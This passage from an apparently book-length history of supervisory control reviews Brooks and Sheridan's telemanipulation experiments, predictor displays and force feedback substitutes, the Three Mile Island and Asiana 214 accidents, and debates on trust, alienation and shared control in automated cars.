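Supervisory control improved on the joystick and the switches in every task. Its advantage over a master-slave arm without force feedback depended on whether the task required a sense of touch. Picking up loose blocks did not require touch, and the operator's hand did it faster than the computer. The gains were greatest for fetching and returning the tool, where the operator only had to press a button. Untrained people gained more than trained ones, presumably because the computer's part of the job took the same time for both.

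Supervisory control also led to fewer errors in most conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan's conference paper on the same experiments, reports fewer errors in every case. The thesis, however, reports no advantage in errors over the master-slave arm for digging. For fetching the tool, it describes the difference from master-slave control with force feedback as probably too small to support statistically. Supervisory control also introduced a new kind of error, because people sorting blocks in quick succession sometimes pressed the wrong button and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket.

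The method of comparison favored supervisory control in two ways. First, the times did not include writing the programs, which matters much more for a task that comes up once than for one that operators repeat all day. Second, nobody removed the nut or turned the valve under supervisory control in the timed trials. Brooks and Sheridan estimated those times by adding the time people took to reach the nut or valve manually to the constant time the computer took for the rest, which assumes that handing over to the computer takes no time.

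In another respect, they gave manual control the best possible conditions, with no time delay or slow video picture. They had hoped to test both but did not have them ready in time, and they argued that both could only make supervisory control look better. They were probably right, although supervision would not have removed all the effects of a delay. The operator still had to place the hand on the nut, and Black had found that delay affected precise positioning the most.

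The experiments had few subjects. Four trained subjects had practiced for about 20 hours on average and two untrained ones for 3 hours, but only three people did each of the first four tasks. Only one person did the valve and digging tasks, and it must have been Brooks, who did all six tasks. Brooks had practiced for more than 200 hours and knew the system intimately, yet one of the trained subjects beat Brooks's times, with fewer errors, after five minutes of practice. With individual differences this large, the ranking of the control modes is more believable than any exact ratio between them.

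Sheridan and Verplank had expected supervisory control to outperform direct control once tasks became complex enough. The experiments neither confirmed nor refuted this, because Brooks and Sheridan had chosen the tasks to represent undersea work and had no independent measure of complexity. When they tried to infer complexity from completion times under manual control, the ranking of some tasks depended on whether people had used the joystick or the switches.

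They saw no reason in principle why the master-slave arm with force feedback should stay ahead, because a computer could at least copy the operator's best movement. In practice the computer lost time on calculations and followed rather rigid paths, while people adapted as they went. Subjects also needed rests between manual runs because of boredom and fatigue, but did the supervisory runs back to back. They had not planned this comparison, so it is only a hint that supervision is less tiring.

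The supervisor must also be able to intervene, and a master-slave arm makes this awkward. The master stays still while the computer moves the remote arm, so their positions no longer match when the supervisor takes over. Aligning them at once would make the remote arm jump. SUPERMAN therefore kept the mismatch at takeover and then removed it gradually.

To test takeover, Brooks and Sheridan had two people watch the remote arm draw a random path, seize control when it entered a marked circle, and steer around an imaginary wall. Both took about two seconds longer on average with the joystick than with the mismatched master, and they generally strayed further from the ideal path. Their errors rose just after takeover and at the corner. Brooks and Sheridan attributed the increases partly to reaction time, and concluded that operators should have both kinds of control.

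Researchers elsewhere reported similar results. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Starr (1981) of the University of New Mexico reported shorter completion times with supervisory control than with manual control, and a preference for supervisory control. Starr called this evaluation preliminary.

### Predictor displays

An operator who keeps manual control can still avoid some of the waits by using a predictor display. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966) at Stanford had thirty people steer a vehicle along a course at 2 to 5 miles an hour with a delay of 2.6 seconds.

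Noyes and Sheridan developed a predictor for manipulators in 1984. The operator's commands went to the remote arm and, at the same time, to a computer model of it. The computer drew the model as a line figure on top of the delayed video. When the operator moved the control and stopped, the line figure moved immediately, and the arm in the video caught up one round-trip delay later. The operator could meanwhile continue from the predicted position instead of waiting for the video.

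Sheridan (1984), in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, reported that with delays of 1 to 3 seconds, the predictor reliably reduced completion times "by 50-150 percent" for a variety of tasks. A completion time cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so Sheridan probably meant that people took 50 to 150 percent longer without the predictor, which would be a reduction of 33 to 60 percent with it. In the ten-move illustration, the job takes 56 percent longer without the predictor, near the low end of the 50 to 150 percent range.

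The accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the model. A model of the arm can show where the hand will be, but to show that a peg will jam or a block will slip, it must also include the objects and the forces between them. Sheridan thought predictors could follow other moving objects if the operator marked reference points on them in successive video frames. By 1987, experimenters had demonstrated the technique with a model of an arm, but not with an arm and a moving vehicle together.

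### Impedance, sound and vibration

Other experiments concerned how an arm should behave when it touches something. An arm's *impedance* is its resistance to being moved, which depends on its stiffness, damping and mass. For example, if a hand inserting a peg is 1 centimeter out of line with the hole, it presses sideways with 10 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, but with only 1 newton at 100 newtons per meter. The softer hand is less likely to jam the peg, but it also holds its position less firmly against a disturbance.

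Sheridan compared using several manipulators to a carpenter carrying several hammers or a golfer carrying many clubs. Engineers could instead send one manipulator into space and let the operator adjust its impedance. Raju built an experimental master-slave arm in 1986 to study whether this was feasible. Sheridan wrote the following year that research on the problem had hardly begun.

In *Sensory substitution for force feedback in space teleoperation*, a doctoral thesis that Sheridan supervised, Massimino (1992) measured the force at the remote hand and presented it to the operator as sound or vibration. For vibration, small vibrators on the fingertips and palm shook harder as the force increased. People used this feedback to put a peg in a hole reasonably quickly and with a high success rate.

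When there is a delay, sound and vibration have the advantage of not pushing the controlling hand, so they do not set off the cycle of hitting and retreating. But the information still arrives late, and the operator has to learn what it means. The strength of a vibration shows the size of a force but not its direction. Sheridan had noted in 1987 that nobody had managed to return patterns of touch to the skin of the controlling hand. Most of the successes had come from showing the patterns on a screen or applying them to skin elsewhere.

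### Later telerobots

Laboratory tasks differ from work outside the laboratory in their goals and consequences as well as their difficulty. Subjects know exactly what counts as success and lose at most a bonus if they cause a collision, whereas supervisors doing real work may have to figure out the goal themselves, under changing conditions, with equipment they cannot replace. Sheridan acknowledged in 1987 that the field had essentially no accepted standards for judging one manipulator system better than another, and he called for much larger controlled comparisons between teleoperators and astronauts working by hand.

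Experience outside MIT supported some of the findings. In *Human factors in telemanipulation*, Draper reviewed what engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had learned from working with about ten manipulators. Draper thought force feedback was helpful in many applications but not necessary for good manipulation, which agrees with the block-sorting results. Draper also found that moving a master arm was more efficient than setting speeds if the remote arm could keep up with the operator, but that speed control was better for slow arms. The ranking in the SUPERMAN experiments may therefore apply only to responsive arms like the E-2.

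Draper expected continuous manual control to remain the most important human role in remote manipulation for some time. He was also wary of making telepresence a goal for supervisory systems. An operator who becomes absorbed in moving the arm might resist going back to monitoring it.

Later telerobots used some of the remedies from these experiments. ROTEX had predictive displays, and researchers still add vibration and sound to force feedback in remote assembly. Better hardware and software have changed how the operator gives instructions. With SUPERMAN, the operator had to move the manipulator's hand to each nut or block manually before the computer could take over. In the 2026 study of a simulated lunar arm, the operator only had to look at the target.

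The joystick did best on the precise tasks in 2026 but on none of the six SUPERMAN tasks in 1979. This may be because a hand resting on a nut gives the computer a much more exact starting position than an eye tracker does.

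## Aircraft, process plants and vehicles, and the limits of supervision

A telerobot can be close to its supervisor. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), an essay that Sheridan evidently wrote in the late 1980s, describes how telerobots develop in six stages, from work done by hand to one person supervising several machines. In the later stages, the supervisor's computer can be any distance from the computer at the task, including the few meters between a cockpit and an engine.

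The book's third chapter applies supervisory control in this wide sense. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy is an elevator operator who presses "door open" when another passenger approaches, overriding the automatic closing. Factory robots also came to fit supervisory control, because someone had to teach them each new job, which was expensive for small batches, and might have to stand by in case they failed.

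### What the supervisor does

| | Airliner with a flight management system | Nuclear or chemical control room | Car with adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Route, altitudes and speeds | Output, and when to start up or shut down | Route and speed |
| Enters | Waypoints, limits and autopilot modes | Target temperatures, pressures and flows | Speed and gap to the car ahead |
| Watches | Flight path, airspeed and mode display | Instruments, trends and alarms | Road, traffic and system status |
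| Takes over by | Disconnecting the automation and flying by hand | Working valves and pumps, or shutting down | Braking or steering |

An airliner's automation switches between modes during a flight, such as climbing, leveling off or holding a heading, and the same control can have different effects depending on the mode. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows the current mode. Barshi (2024) explains in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that pilots have to know which mode should come next and check that it does.

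Control room operators often have more to watch at once. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a lecture from the 2004 course, describes a refinery controller that keeps 20 to 30 variables within limits by adjusting six to eight others, typically valves. Because one valve affects several variables, an operator who sees it move may not know what the computer is correcting. Process plant operators have their own ways of coping, such as changing alarm settings to get earlier warnings, comparing readings with another reactor's, and leaving doors open or putting up sticky notes as reminders.

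Drivers have less training than pilots and often only seconds to react. On a railway, the track fixes most of the route, so the driver mainly supervises speed and stopping. In a 1995 paper cited by de Winter and colleagues, Sheridan noted that operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants must keep their hands off in critical situations, because people can be slow and unreliable.

### Three Mile Island

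On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania intervened when they should not have. A pump failure had shut down the reactor, and a relief valve had opened to reduce pressure in the cooling system. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve was shut because of a control room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

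Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the water. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, training had conditioned the operators to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a specified level. They feared the system was filling completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core lost its water and was severely damaged. If they had not cut the flow, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

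The control room made the mistake hard to notice. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, several instruments went off scale, and the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that even before the accident, at least 52 alarms had always been lit.

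An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture attributes the operators' error to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest. This may be part of the explanation, but the lecture also says that no instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself. The operators had to infer it from the pressurizer, and with this kind of leak the inference was wrong. In the estimator's terms, their C was wrong because the pressurizer reading no longer corresponded to the reactor's water level.

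A similar incident had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in a memorandum that at full power the core might well have lost its cover of water. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do.

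### Asiana Flight 214

The second accident happened two decades after the book, on 6 July 2013, when an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people aboard died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the crew lost track of what the automation was doing.

The airplane was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. But the airplane was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which can control airspeed by adjusting the engines, into HOLD, a mode in which it does not. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer all missed the change.

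At 500 feet, the airspeed had just reached the correct 137 knots, so a single glance at it would have been reassuring. But it was falling rapidly, with the engines still at idle. The airplane was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, fast enough to lose 500 feet in 25 seconds, when about 700 feet a minute would have kept it on the right path. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100, when the airplane could no longer do it.

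The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it as contributing factors. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, accepts more training as one answer but asks whether some systems have too many modes for a busy crew to understand. This seems the more important question, since a crew trained to watch for HOLD could still be surprised by another mode. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed off course. Barshi thinks the plane probably strayed in part because the pilots did not realize that the autopilot was still holding a heading instead of following the programmed route.

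### Where supervision breaks down

When automation rarely fails, its supervisors get little practice at catching failures and little reason to expect them. de Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked later in an emergency if the automation had always worked than if it had worked half the time, perhaps because they assumed the car would deal with the problem. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Better automation can therefore make failures rarer but more dangerous. In some studies, however, drivers who had a reason to keep looking noticed more of their surroundings with automation than without it.

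The supervisor's workload can also change suddenly from too little to too much. Zuboff (1981) describes an airline pilot, bored and angry, whose expensive training has led to a job "babysitting" a control panel. When something fails, the supervisor may have to diagnose the fault, respond to alarms and take control at once. Sheridan raises a similar concern about air traffic controllers who watch the screen only when a computer warns them of a possible collision. They might not have time to drop another task, understand the situation, make a decision and contact the aircraft.

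One proposed solution is adaptive automation, which changes how much the computer does when, for example, the operator is overloaded or performing poorly. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, researchers consider it a promising way to counter complacency and loss of skill. Sheridan sees practical difficulties, such as measuring workload quickly and reliably and deciding how long the computer should wait before taking control.

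Skills fade when people do not use them. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people learned to keep a model airplane level and pointed straight ahead. After one or two years without practice they did worse, but they regained their skill in about 15 minutes. That is soon enough for someone returning to a job, but too slow for a crew with 25 seconds to act. Short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots did, but this evidence is weaker because the two groups flew different types of aircraft.

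After the Asiana crash, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the airline to provide more manual flying in training and in regular service. This was sensible, but the accident does not show that the skill of the pilot flying had faded. The NTSB found that this pilot had inadequate training in visual approaches and so may never have learned to fly them well.

Sheridan lists seven conditions for trusting a machine: reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention, usefulness and user dependence. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, trace two of these, robustness and understandability, to the 1992 book. A robust machine keeps working when conditions change. Explication of intention means that the machine shows what it is about to do, for example by displaying the next mode. User dependence is an odd condition for trust, because needing a machine is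 no evidence that it works. Perhaps Sheridan meant that people come to trust a machine they cannot do without.

Lee and See argue that trust should match what the automation can do, ideally function by function. At Three Mile Island, the light reliably showed that the system had sent a signal, but the operators trusted it to show the valve's position. Operators at some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers, so they rejected them and lost much of the benefit. Trusting people are not necessarily worse supervisors. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency caught 53.4 percent of automation failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Barshi advises air traffic controllers to maintain "proper paranoia", which must be difficult with a machine that almost always works.

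It is often unclear who is responsible when supervision fails. Sheridan points out that a hardware failure can usually be detected and then blamed on the machine or its makers. More often, the cause is some combination of unusual conditions, software not designed for them, and a slight misunderstanding by the operator. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island called the operators' actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident. But it attributed the poor training, procedures and control room design behind those actions to the utility, its suppliers and the regulator. Sheridan wanted system developers to have clear guidelines on who has authority and who is responsible. Without them, blame may fall on the nearest person. In a 2022 study, people who read about a crash after a sudden automation failure blamed the driver more than the manufacturer or lawmakers.

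### Alienation

Sheridan was also concerned with how automation affects the people who work with it, the subject of his 1980 article "Computer Control and Human Alienation". He later summarized the article as arguing that users often do not understand what a computer is doing or why, and so do not quite trust it, yet sometimes expect it to know more than it does. In 1983 Sheridan and others presented a conference paper on adapting automation to "man, culture and society". According to Martin, the paper discussed how far automation should go, using a scale of the "degrees of assistance" a computer might provide.

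The late-1980s essay gives alienation six meanings. Operators no longer have contact with the product. Their work changes, and they can lose skill and identity as a result. They may be anxious because they cannot tell what the machine will do next, feel inferior to it, feel enslaved by it, or abandon responsibility for what it does.

In the undated statement for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan gives a longer list:

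- physical and temporal separation from the task
- actual or threatened unemployment
- erratic mental workload
- centralized management and loss of worker control
- desocialization
- deskilling
- intimidation by the computer's power
- technological illiteracy
- mystification and misplaced trust
- a sense of not being productive
- diffusion and abandonment of responsibility
- a sense of enslavement

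Temporal separation could mean programming a machine in the afternoon to run overnight and never seeing it work. Desocialization could happen when one person in a control room replaces a crew who used to talk to each other on the plant floor. Zuboff's pilot may not feel productive because there is nothing to do on a good flight. A worker who spends a whole shift answering alarms may feel enslaved.

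The book's last chapter probably makes much the same argument. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides on social implications, which cite the book, list centralized management, desocialization, deskilling and technological illiteracy. They also credit Sheridan with the future issue "reliability vs. creativity", one of the dilemmas in the essay.

Organizations want to eliminate human error, but people facing a new problem have to experiment. According to Sheridan, many analysts of industrial accidents thought that operators with more freedom to make small errors would have discovered what was going wrong and prevented the large ones. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode an automatic safety system, which is an argument for giving them less freedom, but they did it to obey a rule about the water level, so the accident is also an argument against training people to follow rules rigidly.

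Sheridan proposed educating operators and giving them a say in whether and how an employer introduces the machines. These remedies also address forms of alienation that better engineering cannot. Even if a machine never failed and needed no monitoring, its operators could still be isolated, bored and less skilled than before.

### Sharing or trading control in cars

Engineers disagree about whether people should supervise automated driving at all. The 2022 paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of classroom debates, so Abbink and de Winter argue opposite sides more strongly than they might elsewhere. Abbink wants drivers to share control through forces on the steering wheel or gas pedal for as long as they are responsible for catching failures. De Winter prefers to trade control and let the automation drive wherever it can.

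Abbink argues that shared control lets drivers feel what the automation is about to do and correct it without switching it off. The strongest evidence comes from a 2008 simulator study in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that the everyday benefits of shared control are small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers averaged 7.4 centimeters from the center of the lane with shared control and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 kilometers an hour instead of 105.7, which may have cancelled some of the safety benefit. Forces on the wheel can also annoy drivers when the automation steers differently from what they intend.

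De Winter's best evidence concerns emergency steering around a pedestrian. He took results from another simulator study and supposed that the automation steers correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 percent. Out of 1,000 emergencies, there would be 10 collisions with the automation in full control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Shared control did worse because it still depended on the driver to steer correctly.

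The 99 percent figure is an assumption, although de Winter calculates that full automation would still do better at 75 percent. A more serious problem is that an emergency system acts for a moment and needs no supervision, so its success does not show that a driver can monitor a car for an hour and then take over safely. Abbink would exclude such systems from the debate for much the same reason. De Winter calls that an attempt to define away a counterexample, but Abbink seems right about handovers. The 2008 study is also narrow, because it tested a silent failure at about the worst possible moment.

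Petermeijer, the third author, describes a more direct comparison on a test track, where the same control algorithm steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. They preferred shared control, which let them correct the path, although they had to push against the wheel to do so. Petermeijer warns that after long use drivers might keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander, and says there is little evidence on whether shared control keeps them mentally engaged.

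Petermeijer's compromise depends largely on how much warning the automation can give. Mercedes-Benz's system allowed drivers to read the news on certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometers an hour, with 10 seconds' notice before they had to take over. A car at that speed travels 167 meters in 10 seconds, so the system has to detect situations it can't handle at least that far ahead. This is feasible in slow motorway traffic but much harder on a city street, where a pedestrian can step out at any time. The 2025 design method by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle uses simulated drivers, which may help designers find unsafe handovers.

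### What accidents can show

Accident investigators can show that a particular confusion is possible and what would have prevented it, but not how often supervisors fail, because they seldom hear about crews that notice the wrong mode in time. Crash totals are also hard to interpret on their own. US automakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology between July 2021 and May 2022, but that number means little without the distance driven, the types of road, and how often people driving manually would have crashed there.

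The President's Commission said that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in the more than 400 reactor-years that US plants had operated. It based this on the probabilities in a 1974 risk study, not on the accident itself. If such accidents happen independently at a constant rate, one accident in 400 reactor-years is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate between about one in 70 and one in 16,000 reactor-years.

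Watching people at work reveals habits that might not appear in an accident report, such as using sticky notes in control rooms, but an observer is unlikely to be there for a rare failure. Researchers can produce failures in a simulator, but participants then encounter them far more often than at work and may expect them. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore recommended moving back and forth between real systems, simulators and simpler laboratory tasks.

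Even reliable failure rates would not settle how far to automate. De Winter sees a moral case for automation because about 1.35 million people die on the roads each year, and attributes most of these deaths to human error. Petermeijer answers that drivers are legally responsible whenever the car works as designed, so crashes naturally appear in accident statistics as the driver's fault. Petermeijer also cites surveys in which people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were considerably safer than human drivers. Sheridan thought the limits on automation should depend on users' education, expectations, creativity and responsibility, so a society could reject a system even if it had fewer accidents.
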